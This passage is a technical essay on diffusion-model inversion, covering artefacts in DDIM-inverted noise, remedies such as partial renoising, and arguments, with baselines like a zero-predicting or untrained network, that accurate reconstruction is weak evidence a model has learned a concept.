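Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, show the effect in Flux with the prompt "A car", where an array with the right values in the wrong pattern gave a visibly degraded picture. They detect such patterns with the power spectrum, which breaks the array into waves and measures the strength of each. Independent noise has the same expected strength at nearly every frequency, while smooth patches add too much strength at low frequencies. Measuring the correlation between nearby values detects the same problem more directly.

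### Traces of the picture in inverted noise

Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024), in *There and Back Again*, tested DDIM inversion by measuring correlations within the noise it produces. They generated pictures from known noise, inverted them in 100 steps without guidance and compared the result with the true noise. Their score averages the 20 strongest correlations between positions in 8 × 8 patches, so genuine noise scores about 0.04 by chance. Inverted noise scored 0.155 in Stable Diffusion XL and 0.498 in DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model that works on pixels. In the pixel models, the outlines of objects were visible in the inverted noise.

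The traces were strongest where the picture was smooth, such as in sky or plain backgrounds. Staniszewski and colleagues called a pixel plain if it differed from its neighbours by less than a small threshold. The inverted noise should have a standard deviation of 1, but in DeepFloyd IF it was 0.46 in plain areas and 0.72 elsewhere. In Stable Diffusion XL the figures were 0.87 and 0.96. All seven models they tested showed the same difference between regions, and they found similar patterns in flow models.

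Using more steps reduces the correlation but does not eliminate it. In DeepFloyd IF, going from 50 to 1,000 steps lowered the correlation score from 0.61 to 0.25, still about six times the score of genuine noise.

### Errors in the first few steps

To find where the traces come from, Staniszewski and colleagues started each inversion step from the exact latent on the original sampling path, so that earlier errors could not affect it. They did this for 4,000 images and 50 steps. In the DiT model, the first 5 steps, nearest the clean image, caused 60% of the total error in plain areas and 45% of the total error elsewhere. The noise predictions in those steps also varied too little in plain areas.

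This makes sense given how DDIM inversion begins. It gives the network a clean latent labeled as slightly noisy and has it predict the noise. A patch of clear sky contains no noise, so the prediction there is too uniform. Because DDIM inversion adds only the predicted noise, the result lacks the fine random variation that the sampler's own path would have had in that patch.

Min, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SSI-DM*, trace the same early errors to a mathematical singularity. Close to the data manifold, the correct noise prediction becomes extremely sensitive to its input. At a noise strength of 0.01, the correct prediction is roughly the latent's displacement from the nearest clean image divided by 0.01. Moving the latent by 0.01 away from natural images therefore changes the prediction by about 1, the typical size of the noise. The two accounts are compatible, since a network is likely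 to make large errors where the correct answer changes so quickly.

### Why the traces hinder editing

Because the starting noise sets the layout, a patch of noise with too little variation tends to stay plain under a new prompt. Staniszewski and colleagues measured this by changing the prompts and saving the new pictures as PNG files, which use fewer bits for smooth areas. In DeepFloyd IF, areas that were plain in the source image needed 17% fewer bits per pixel when sampling began from inverted noise than from true noise, while other areas needed 7% fewer.

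The pictures also followed the new prompts less closely. Across 1,280 prompt pairs in DeepFloyd IF, inverted noise lowered CLIP similarity to the new prompt from 0.649 to 0.614 and raised similarity to the old one from 0.273 to 0.353.

These results cover only half of editability, because they don't show whether an edit preserves what should stay the same. Staniszewski and colleagues also count a larger difference from the source picture as an improvement, but someone changing a cat into a tiger usually wants to keep the room. Fresh random noise produced the largest difference, although it preserves nothing of the source.

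### Starting from a slightly noisy image

An earlier remedy, pix2pix-zero, corrects the predictions during inversion. According to *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, it makes five gradient updates at each step to reduce correlations between pixels and bring the values closer to a standard Gaussian. Staniszewski and colleagues instead skip the steps that cause the most problems. They add a little random noise to the image with the ordinary noising formula, then run DDIM inversion on the result. Replacing 4% of 50 inversion steps means skipping two.

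The comparison used 2,000 images that Stable Diffusion XL generated from COCO captions. After an edit, the image should be less similar to the old caption, so a lower similarity score is better.

| Starting noise | Correlation score | PSNR of copy | Similarity to old caption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True noise | 0.08 | – | 31.9 | – |
| DDIM inversion | 0.16 | 27.6 | 35.0 | 7.2 |
| pix2pix-zero | 0.15 | 27.4 | 34.9 | 22.1 |
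| DPM-Solver (first order), reversed | 0.09 | 22.6 | 34.8 | 7.1 |
| Random noise replacing 2% of steps | 0.14 | 27.1 | 34.3 | 7.0 |
| Random noise replacing 4% of steps | 0.09 | 25.7 | 33.6 | 6.9 |

Replacing 4% of the steps removed most of the excess correlation but less than half of the excess similarity to the old caption. Reversing DPM-Solver reduced the correlations just as much but barely helped the edits, so low correlation alone doesn't make noise editable.

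The remedy also reduces fidelity somewhat. Staniszewski and colleagues describe the extra pixel error as too small to notice, which seems to understate it. PSNR fell by 1.9 decibels, and LPIPS rose from 0.10 to 0.14. LPIPS doubled in DiT, while the average pixel error hardly changed in DeepFloyd IF.

Min and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method and found that it also improved fidelity. On bedroom photographs, with a model that works on pixels and takes no prompt, adding noise first reduced the mean squared error from 0.177 to 0.006 and the correlation between horizontal neighbours from 0.134 to 0.050, the same as for genuine noise. Their baseline copies were unusually poor for a 500-step inversion, which left a lot of room for improvement. As they added more noise in another model, the copies improved sharply at first and then gradually moved away from the original. This suggests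 that fidelity and typicality conflict only once there is enough noise to avoid the unstable region.

Because the added noise is random, each run gives a different starting noise and a somewhat different edit. Min and colleagues found that these starting noises could be almost uncorrelated and still produce very similar images. A deterministic sampler gives each exact latent its own path, but two latents that look the same to a viewer can have very different starting noises.

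## Four meanings of "the model represents this concept"

Fidelity, editability and typicality describe an inversion. People also draw conclusions about the model, for instance that it must represent galaxies because it can rebuild a photograph of one. That could mean any of four things:

1. Reachability: some input, however unusual, makes the model output an image of the concept.
2. Typical generation: typical noise, with a stated prompt, gives such images with non-negligible probability.
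3. Text control: text, or a vector in the text space, calls up varied new instances of the concept and combines with other concepts.
4. Internal use: a feature inside the network (a pattern in its activations) tracks the concept, and altering the feature changes the output accordingly.

Let A be the set of images that show the concept, and G(z_T, c) the picture that the sampler makes from starting noise z_T and prompt embedding c. For reachability, a single pair of inputs with G(z_T, c) in A is enough. Typical generation requires

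$$\Pr_{z_T\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[\,G(z_T,c)\in A\,\big]\;\ge\; p$$

for a chosen prompt and threshold p. Both choices matter. With no prompt, a sampler that matched its training data perfectly would draw a pay phone only as often as pay phones appear in the data. A run of failures also doesn't prove that the probability is zero. If none of 300 samples shows the concept, the rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would give at least one success 95% of the time.

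Text control implies typical generation with a suitable prompt, and typical generation implies reachability. Internal use is the most informative about how the model works, but it doesn't imply text control, because a feature could respond to something that no prompt produces.

The pictures also can't tell us whether a model uses a concept internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares tiny networks that each draw one picture by computing a colour for every pixel position. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and another learned by gradient descent to draw exactly the same skull. The evolved network built the skull from fairly separate, reusable parts, while the trained one split the same regularities into disconnected pieces that interfered with each other. Changing the evolved network's weights varied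 its picture in much more meaningful ways than changing the trained network's weights did. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a network that draws one picture is very different from Stable Diffusion, but the example shows that networks with identical outputs can work differently inside.

### Rare objects

Reachability and typical generation can differ greatly for rare objects. In *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, with the category's name as the prompt. A classifier that is right on about 88% of real photographs recognised only about half of the images for the rarest quarter of categories. Many of these categories, such as pay phones and oxygen masks, had appeared thousands of times in the training data.

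Samuel and colleagues suspected that the model generates a rare object correctly from only a limited part of the noise space. Their method, SeedSelect, searches for that part by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the starting noise by gradient descent until the picture resembles a few reference photographs in both its CLIP features and its image latent. The classifier then recognised more of the pictures, and their overall quality barely changed (an FID of 6.5 against 6.4).

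So pay phones are reachable, and typical noise produces rare objects perhaps half the time. It is less clear that the search recovered something the model had already learned. The search could change every number in the starting noise and used reference photographs of the right object, so some of the object's appearance may have come from those photographs. One could check by running SeedSelect on a category missing from the training data. If it worked equally well, its success with pay phones would be little evidence of what the model had learned about them.

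### Four hard cases

The table gives a verdict on four harder cases, using the model's original weights.

| Case | Reachability | Typical generation | Text control | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A galaxy, in a model trained only on dogs | Yes | No | No, the model takes no text | No evidence |
| A horned, bearded, spotted raccoon | Yes | Sometimes, with a long prompt | Partly | Plausible for the parts, untested for the whole |
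| A new logo | Yes | No | No | Tracking at most |
| A style with no name | Yes | Only with a learned vector | Yes, through the vector | Untested |

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, inverted galaxy photographs with a model trained only on dog faces, and the model reconstructed them well. It generates only dogs from ordinary random noise. They also produced new galaxy images by searching near the inverted noise, which shows that the model can reach more galaxy images than the ones inverted, though galaxies are still not typical outputs. They could distinguish noise inverted from galaxies from noise inverted from dogs, but that difference is in the model's input and doesn't show that the network contains a galaxy feature.

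The raccoon comes from *ADAPT* (2026), which uses it as an example of a prompt so unusual that earlier methods for combining attributes still handle it poorly. The animal has no name, but text control doesn't require one. The model has text control of the concept if the long prompt produces many different raccoons of this kind, and they keep their horns, beards and spots when placed on a bicycle or in the snow. In practice, the images often lack some of the attributes in the prompt.

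*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that rare prompts are mostly uncommon combinations of common adjectives and nouns, such as a hairy frog on a spotted lizard. A good picture of the raccoon would therefore be evidence about horns, beards, spots and the model's ability to combine them, but it wouldn't show that a single feature stands for the whole animal. One could test whether the parts have separate features by suppressing whatever tracks "spotted". If they do, the model should still produce a raccoon with horns and a beard, but without spots. The paper's method does better on unusual combinations than on abstract words such as "aura", which may have no familiar visible parts to combine.

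Logos are hard in a different way, because a particular logo is an exact design and a combination of familiar parts won't match it. An accurate inversion can copy a photograph of a logo, but users want the logo on new mugs and shirts. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LogoSticker*, pasted each logo at random positions on plain backgrounds and learned a pseudo-word for it by textual inversion. The pseudo-word's attention settled on the logo, unlike that of the ordinary word "logo", but the pseudo-word couldn't reproduce the design until they also fine-tuned the noise-predicting network. For likeness to the logo, users gave ordinary textual inversion an average rating of 1.46 and the full method 4.46. Text can therefore control the logo only in the altered model.

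Zhu, Chen and colleagues show the attention result on the training images, where the logo is the only thing on a plain background. The result seems to meet half of what internal use requires, since something in the original network can locate a logo that the network can't draw. But a word that had come to mean "the patch that stands out" would attract attention to the same place.

Suppose a style has no name and no ordinary prompt produces it, but a vector learned by textual inversion produces it in pictures of many subjects. Text control then holds, because its definition allows vectors as well as words, but the style is not accessible through ordinary language. The closest measured example I would offer concerns combinations of attributes.

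In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. In place of a prompt, the models took a short vector giving colour and size. With the ordinary vector, some of the five training runs succeeded after about 8,000 steps and others kept failing. With an exaggerated colour, such as RGB values of (0.3, 0.3, 0.7) instead of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), every run succeeded from about 6,000 steps. Adding a "blue" component to the vector worked equally early.

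On photographs of celebrities, the model kept drawing women without hats when prompted for women with hats, throughout 2 million steps. Altering the vector did produce women with hats. Park and colleagues call this competence without performance, drawing on cognitive science's distinction between having an ability and showing it in a given situation.

This is better evidence of learning than a successful inversion, because three colour values can't contain a picture, unlike the 16,384 noise values in an inversion. The same changes to the vector also failed earlier in training, so the ability must have come from training. But Park and colleagues altered a vector that enters the network, so their result is more direct evidence of text control than of internal use.

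Memorised images are a mixed case of another kind, since ordinary sampling produces them readily but hardly varies them.

### Representation as recoverability

On one account, a successful round trip would be enough for representation. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, consider a network f that turns an input x into features h, and a readout procedure π that turns features into a signal s, such as a picture or a category. They define

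$$h \text{ represents } s \iff s = \pi(h)$$

Features can represent a signal regardless of what caused them. Many different features can represent the same signal, and the spread of all these features is the signal's representation size.

Onoo and colleagues measured this in networks including VGG19, an image classifier. They added noise to the features of a photograph, then searched for the image whose features best matched the result. In the lower layers, they could move the features by a correlation distance (one minus the correlation) of 0.7 and still recover the image to within 0.1. Photographs that the classifier labelled correctly had larger representation sizes than those it mislabelled, and images of pure noise had a size of zero.

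The account also allows for error. A reference mapping gives the true signal for each input, and features misrepresent an input when the readout differs from that signal. If a person sees a rope and reports a snake, the report is the readout, and the brain activity misrepresents the rope as a snake. To rule out trivial cases, the account requires the system to read at least two different signals correctly.

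In an inversion, the starting noise serves as the features and the sampler as the readout. If sampling returns the galaxy photograph, the noise represents that photograph by definition. This holds even for the network that always predicts zero noise, which returns any photograph correctly without having learned anything about it.

The definition isn't wrong about this, since it concerns the noise and one particular picture, whereas "the model represents galaxies" is a claim about the model and a category. To support that claim, we would have to treat the category as the signal, and the readout would need a classifier to turn the picture into the label "galaxy". The classifier might then be the only part of the system that distinguishes galaxies from anything else.

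### Use and error

The usual objection to accounts of this kind is that information can be recoverable from a system that doesn't use it. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) raise this objection in *Decoding the Brain* about brain scan studies, where researchers train a classifier to identify what a person is seeing from patterns of activity. Such classifiers identify the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from area MT+, even though most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. The classifiers evidently use different patterns from the ones the brain relies on.

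Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish what information a state carries, whether its format makes that information usable, and whether the system uses it. They don't rank these notions, since each suits different research. Only the third requires causal evidence, such as a change in behaviour when researchers alter the state. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) is stricter and requires the system's operations to be sensitive to what the state is about.

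The objection needs adjusting for inversion, because here the readout is the model's own sampler. The sampler certainly uses the starting noise, since different noise gives a different picture. But a round trip doesn't show that anything in the process depends on the picture being of a galaxy, rather than on where its bright and dark patches are.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these requirements into experiments on language models. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information for its task, and if they could in principle be wrong about it. The test for information is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the property from the activations. The test for use is to alter the activations so that probes become less certain of the property while probes for other properties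 give nearly the same answers. If the model uses the information, its performance should then worsen in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. Erasing whether the subject is singular should bring both closer to 50%. A switch to "was" would also change the model's performance, but it would not be evidence that the model had used the erased information.

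The same test could apply to pictures. If a researcher erases only the information that probes decode as "tiger" while a model is generating a tiger in a room, the picture should still show the same room, with an animal of no clear species in it. If the furniture changes too, the intervention has disturbed other information.

To test whether a representation can be wrong, Harding proposes correcting the activations and checking whether the output improves. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the cause, changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

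Philosophers disagree about whether error belongs among the criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the verdicts less general. For inversion, though, it is useful to ask whether error is possible. An accurate round trip returns the same kind of object it started with, whether a galaxy or a toaster. It can introduce blur, which Onoo and colleagues' definition could count as misrepresentation, but it cannot misrepresent one kind of object as another.

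A prompt can fail to produce a picture that the model is able to generate. In another experiment, Park and colleagues trained models on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and hid the word "red" from some of the triangles' prompts. As they hid it more often, requests for a blue triangle produced purple triangles and then red ones, much as image generators may draw a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. With the word hidden from half of the triangles' prompts, three of five runs still failed after 2,000 training steps, but exaggerating the blue in the request gave correct pictures after about 1,000.

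This is close to Harding's correction test, except that Park and colleagues corrected the input. A test of internal use would leave the input unchanged, switch the colour feature identified by probes from red to blue, and check that the model still draws a triangle.

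## Why reconstruction from noise is weak evidence of representation

People often take a good round-trip copy as a sign that the model has learned something about its subject. Their argument has two premises:

1. Sampling from the inverted noise gives a close copy of a galaxy photograph.
2. A model can produce such a copy only if its training taught it what galaxies look like.

A close reconstruction of a galaxy photo shows that training taught the model what galaxies look like only if such a copy is impossible without suitable training. Measuring the reconstruction error settles whether the copy is close, and it often is, but the claim about training usually goes unstated. Inverted noise can contain the whole picture, in which case the network's weights need not contribute anything. The claim seems plausible because starting noise looks like static, and if static contains no picture, the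 galaxy must have come from the weights.

### A network that always predicts zero

For the network that always predicts zero noise, the inversion step is just

$$z_t = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\; z_{t-1}$$

Each step only shrinks the latent a little. Multiplying all the steps together gives

$$z_T = \sqrt{\alpha_T}\; z_0 \approx 0.068\, z_0$$

with the noise schedule of Stable Diffusion v1. Sampling divides by the same number, so it returns the image latent exactly, apart from rounding. This works with any number of steps. It also works at any guidance scale, because the null and prompt predictions are both zero and so is every mixture of them.

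Stable Diffusion's developers scaled its image latents so that their entries have a variance of about 1, which gives them a norm of around 128, similar to real noise. The "starting noise" here is only about 7% as strong, with a norm of about 9.

If the same network starts from random noise, it returns that noise amplified about 15 times. It can reconstruct any photograph, but it never generates an image of a galaxy or anything else.

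Trained models also have the property that makes this example work, so the problem remains even if the second premise is restricted to them. If the network is reasonably smooth and the steps are tiny, every image latent has its own starting noise, including the latents of galaxies, of logos that nobody has designed yet and of pure static, though training changes which latents come from typical noise.

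### Why failure was informative for GANs

Reconstruction was a more useful test for GANs, because a good copy was hard to get. Progressive GAN, for example, makes a 256 × 256 picture (196,608 numbers) from a code of only 512 numbers, so it can't make most possible pictures. Its training determines which ones it can make.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used inversion to find out what GANs had failed to learn. They first compared 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones, using a network that labels every pixel with an object class. A GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences. They then inverted photographs that contained these objects. The GAN left large human figures and fences out of the copies and filled in the scene where they had been.

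A missing fence could also mean that the search for the right code had failed. Gradient descent couldn't recover the codes even for pictures the GAN had generated. Bau and colleagues therefore split the generator in two and searched only for the input to its later layers. These layers can make every picture the whole GAN can make, and some others, so if they can't reproduce a photograph, the whole GAN can't either. On 100 generated pictures, where the correct answer was known, this search was more than 99% accurate, so it probably didn't cause the missing fence.

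They warn that a good copy doesn't show that the whole GAN can make the picture, because the later layers may have received an input that the early layers would never produce. Inverting an image into a diffusion model raises the same problem when the recovered noise is something that ordinary sampling would never produce.

The errors also reflected the training data. A GAN trained on bedrooms turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet, and one trained on churches made indoor scenes look like outdoor ones.

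StyleGAN made reconstruction much less informative. Besides its code, it takes random arrays called noise maps at every resolution, which normally add only fine, unimportant detail. The largest has one number for every pixel. Bethge, Bartz and colleagues (2020), in *One Model to Reconstruct Them All*, kept a StyleGAN trained on faces fixed and trained an encoder to supply both the code and the noise maps for a given photograph. Even when the encoder had also seen only faces, the system copied other subjects well:

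| Photographs | PSNR, encoder trained on faces | PSNR, encoder trained on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Bedrooms | 28.1 | 31.0 |
| Cats | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| Churches | 24.5 | 29.0 |

With a suitable encoder, the face generator copied bedrooms more accurately than faces. When Bethge and colleagues displayed the noise maps as pictures, the photographs were plainly visible in them, and the encoder was barely using the code. When they made the encoder rely on the code alone, the copies captured only the coarse structure of the photographs and were visibly worse.

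A diffusion model's starting noise resembles these noise maps, except that it is the main input. It has as many numbers as the image latent, so inversion doesn't have to compress the latent into a smaller code.

Limiting how much information the user can supply might restore the old test. Cao and Gong (2024), in *Few-Shot Image Generation by Conditional Relaxing Diffusion Inversion*, tried something close to this with a diffusion model trained on faces. They kept its weights fixed and learned corrections to its noise predictions for each picture. All 25 sampling steps could share one correction, or the correction could change up to 15 times. They report that pictures similar to faces need few corrections and others need more, and they propose the number of corrections needed as a measure of how well a model's knowledge carries over to a new subject.

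Their structural similarity scores (SSIM) fit this only partly:

| Pictures | 1 correction | 8 corrections | 15 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies' faces | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Bedrooms | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Sketches of faces | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

More corrections always helped, as expected if they store the picture. But bedrooms scored about as well as babies or better at every setting, and sketches of faces did worst, which surprised Cao and Gong. One reason may be that a correction has to be as large as the picture to change the prediction at every pixel, so even one can hold a lot of information. A test with a code of 512 numbers would be closer to the conditions that made failed reconstructions informative in GANs.

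### Dogs, churches and galaxies

Zhu and colleagues' model, trained only on dogs, provides an empirical counterpart to the zero network. It works directly on the pixels of 256 × 256 images. They inverted photographs of dogs and of subjects the model had never seen, using 60 steps and 1,000 test images. They also trained a linear classifier to distinguish the starting noise of each unfamiliar subject from that of dogs.

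| Subject | Mean absolute error of copy | Accuracy of classifier on the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 | – |
| Human faces | 0.073 | 97% |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 | 99% |
| Churches | 0.074 | 99% |
| Galaxies | 0.067 | 100% |

The dog model reconstructed galaxies with the lowest error, perhaps because so much of a galaxy photograph is black. If accurate reconstruction depended on having learned the subject, dogs should have had the lowest error. The model also reconstructed human faces more accurately than three of the four GAN methods in the same comparison, even though those methods used GANs trained on faces.

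Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model has "sufficient representation ability" for arbitrary images. This is right if it means that the model can produce any image from some starting noise, but a network that always outputs zero can do that too.

The classifier's success doesn't show that the model has sorted the pictures into kinds, because the zero network's dimmed pictures would be just as easy to tell apart as the originals. Zhu and colleagues could still see faint features of the originals in their inverted noise, so some of the classifier's accuracy may come from those features.

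Their most revealing experiment adds randomness during sampling. The DDIM sampler has a setting that controls how much fresh noise is added at each step, from none up to the amount in the original sampler of Ho and colleagues. They inverted a human face and sampled from the result with increasing amounts of fresh noise, and the copy gradually turned into a dog. Fresh noise overwrites the information that inversion stored in the starting noise, and the network has to replace it with what it learned in training.

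The results don't support measuring a model's knowledge of a subject by how much fresh noise a copy can withstand. With a model trained on dogs, pictures of churches withstood more noise than pictures of cats, although cats are much more like dogs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this similarity is the reason, because a cat is easily pulled towards the nearest dog. A stable copy may therefore mean only that the picture is far from anything the model would generate.

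### An untrained network

The dog model was trained on photographs, so it may have learned something general about edges, textures and lighting. Using an untrained network rules this out. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran plain DDIM inversion on 50 pictures of one celebrity, with an empty prompt and a noise-predicting network with random weights. An identity detector's top prediction was still the right person for 43 of the 50 copies (86%).

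The autoencoder that decoded the latents into pixels was trained, so it helped produce a realistic picture. But the untrained network still had to return a latent close enough to the original for the autoencoder to decode. Random weights presumably give predictions that are meaningless but change little from one step to the next, which is all DDIM inversion requires.

Xiang and colleagues also measured how the squared norm of the latent, which they call its energy, changes during inversion. If one adds noise to an image in the ordinary way, the average energy at level t is

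$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = \alpha_t\,\|z_0\|^2 + (1-\alpha_t)\,D$$

where D is the number of entries, 16,384 for Stable Diffusion. The image's share fades while the noise's share grows. Image latents usually have slightly less energy than pure noise, so the total should rise a little. With the trained Stable Diffusion v1.4, it followed the expected curve reasonably well. With the untrained network it fell sharply instead.

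The zero network is an extreme case. It contributes no noise, so the second term is missing and the energy is only α_t‖z_0‖². For an image latent with a norm of 128, the energy at the last level is about 90 standard deviations below the expected value. The copy is still perfect, so looking at it alone would not reveal the collapse.

Researchers have used inversion to argue that models still contain concepts their developers tried to remove. A recognisable copy isn't enough to establish this, because an untrained network can also produce one.

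### How much a good copy should change our minds

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a successful copy, this gives

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{good copy} \mid \text{model learned the concept})}{P(\text{good copy} \mid \text{model did not})}$$

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the copy tells us nothing.

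Suppose we think it equally likely that a model has or hasn't learned what a certain person looks like. If the untrained network stands in for models that haven't, the denominator of the ratio is 0.86. The numerator can't exceed 1, so the ratio is at most 1/0.86 = 1.16, and a recognisable copy raises the probability that the model has learned the person's appearance from 50% to at most 54%. Fifty copies don't determine the untrained network's rate very precisely, but even if it were 74%, roughly the bottom of the 95% interval, the probability would reach at most 57%.

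Asking for a portrait by name can provide much stronger evidence. To take invented figures, a model that has learned the person's face might produce a recognisable portrait in 80% of attempts, and a model that hasn't might do so in 0.1%. A ratio anywhere near 800 would make a recognisable portrait overwhelming evidence that the model had learned the face. This is because a name contains no information about the shape of someone's nose, while inverted noise can contain all of it.

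Requiring a more accurate copy doesn't help much, because the zero network meets any standard of accuracy. Inverting thousands of photographs would measure small differences in error more precisely, but a small difference can have causes other than learning. For example, the dog model's average error was lower for galaxies than for dogs.

A failed copy isn't reliable evidence either, because DDIM inversion can fail on subjects the model draws well. When Zeng and colleagues used a high guidance scale, Stable Diffusion copied pictures of squirrels very badly, even though it had generated them itself. Before interpreting a failure, researchers should check that the procedure recovers generated pictures of the same subject, much as Bau and colleagues checked their search on GAN-generated pictures.

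### Controls that could strengthen the argument

Someone who wants to keep the argument can make the test harder. Each of these controls should give a different result if the model has learned about galaxies:

| Control | Result that would favour learning |
|---|---|
| Test whether the inverted noise is typical | The noise passes |
| Repeat the inversion with an untrained network | Its copies are clearly worse |
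| Repeat it with a model trained without galaxies | Its copies are clearly worse |
| Sample from noise near the inverted noise | New and varied galaxies appear |
| Add fresh noise while sampling | The picture changes but remains a galaxy |
| Hide part of the photograph | The model fills the gap with plausible galaxy |

#### Checking the starting noise

A simple norm check rules out the zero network, and the energy diagnostic rules out the untrained one. A network that has learned only what noise looks like can pass both tests.

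Suppose someone trains a model on latents of pure Gaussian static. As in the one-number example with standard normal data, the ideal noise prediction is √(1−α_t) · z_t, and following the curve exactly leaves every number in the latent unchanged. A photograph's "starting noise" is therefore its own image latent, unscaled. For a latent with a norm of 128, the three cases compare as follows.

| Noise level | Norm after ordinary noising | Zero network | Network trained on static |
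|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| 500 | 128 | 68 | 128 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 9 | 128 |

Tests of correlation between neighbouring values would catch this network, because its "noise" is plainly a picture. But we could defeat those tests as well by adding a term to its prediction:

$$\epsilon(z_t, t) = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\; z_t + R\,z_t$$

Here R is a matrix chosen so that R z_t is always perpendicular to z_t. In the limit of small steps, the extra term rotates the latent without changing its norm. A suitable rotation mixes each number in the latent with thousands of others until the photograph's latent looks like random noise. Running the sampler reverses the rotation and returns the photograph. If the sampler starts from an ordinary random draw instead, it produces more noise, because rotating noise gives noise. A photograph can therefore have starting noise that passes the usual checks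 even though the model would almost never generate a photograph.

Real models show a milder version of this effect. Two independent draws of 196,608 standard normal numbers lie about 627 apart. In the dog model, Zhu and colleagues found that the inverted noises of dogs were 607 apart on average and those of galaxies 612. By this measure, the galaxies' noise was slightly closer to genuine noise than the dogs', although the model doesn't generate galaxies in ordinary use.

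The procedure alone can also produce a passing result. When Staniszewski and colleagues replaced the first inversion steps with random noise, the correlations fell because of the added noise, not because the model had learned more about the picture.

A failed inversion also doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of the subject. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) reports that noise inverted from sketches departs noticeably further from the standard Gaussian than noise inverted from photographs. Sampling from it gave sketch-like pictures even when the prompt asked for a photo. Text-to-image models can draw sketches on request, so the atypical noise must have another cause, probably the large blank areas in sketches, where DDIM inversion leaves the strongest traces.

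#### Untrained and held-out models

An untrained network of the same design shows how well an image can be reconstructed without any training. If the trained model's reconstructions are no better, they are not evidence of learning. The trained model could even do worse, because its predictions may change more sharply from one latent to the next.

If the trained model does better, training has helped, but perhaps only by teaching it how photographs look in general. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the same data without any galaxies. The dog model is an extreme version of this, because it was trained only on dogs. Making this comparison for Stable Diffusion would require finding every galaxy in its huge training set and then training the model again.

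A much easier test would compare reconstructions of things that appeared only after training ended, such as a new logo, with reconstructions of older logos of similar complexity. I expect little difference in accuracy. If the older logos were reconstructed more accurately, we would still need to rule out that they are easier for the autoencoder to compress.

#### New samples near the inverted noise

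New galaxy images are harder than reconstructions to explain without assuming that the model represents galaxies. To make them, Zhu and colleagues inverted 1,000 galaxy photographs with the dog model, stopping at about level 800 of 1,000. They fitted a Gaussian to the resulting arrays and blended each random draw from it with one of the inverted galaxies. They then rejected the roughly 84% of blends whose distances or angles to known galaxy arrays were unusual, and sampled from the rest without adding fresh noise.

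Astrophysicists gave the results an average score of 2.88 out of 5, compared with 1.84 for a rival method that adjusts the model using CLIP. For simulated images of glowing interstellar dust, the scores were 1.52 and 1.35, respectively. Sampling directly from the fitted Gaussian, without blending in a real galaxy, worked poorly.

The dog model clearly contributed something, since it turned the blends into coherent pictures where the zero network would have produced faded galaxies covered in static. But each sample began from a real galaxy, and at level 800 of the model's noise schedule an ordinary noised picture still contains the original at about 31% of its strength. The 1,000 photographs also determined which blends survived. The galaxy shapes could therefore have come from the examples, while the model contributed general skills such as removing noise and drawing clean edges.

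One way to separate these would be to vary the number of examples. If a model given 10 photographs produced types of galaxy that none of them show, those types probably didn't come from the photographs. Repeating the procedure with a model trained on images of galaxies would also show how much that training adds.

#### Hiding part of the picture

Image restoration is a useful comparison because researchers can control how much of the picture the model receives. *FB-GDM* (2026) used a model trained only on faces to sharpen 30 blurred photographs of other things. The results kept the main structures of the originals and showed no face-like artefacts. A blurred photograph still fixes the position and colour of everything large, so the model didn't need to represent what the photograph showed.

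Filling a gap is more demanding. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) covered part of each picture with a box and had diffusion models trained on faces fill in the missing part. The models completed faces convincingly, but in photographs of animals they often invented structure resembling their training data. Simpler restoration methods filled the gap with a smooth patch, which made the failure easy to see.

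The same approach would work for galaxies. One could mask the centre of a photograph, exclude it from the inversion, and see how the model fills it in. A network trained only on dogs might also continue a spiral arm smoothly into the gap, so one would still need to compare the result with that of a model that has never seen a galaxy.

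## What a learned word embedding shows about the model

Textual inversion gives the model less information about a subject than a partly hidden photograph does, because everything learned about the subject has to fit into one word vector. A pseudo-word that reproduces the subject is therefore better evidence of what the model's weights encode than a good copy made from inverted noise, but it is still weak evidence that the model had learned the subject in training.

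### How much fits into one vector

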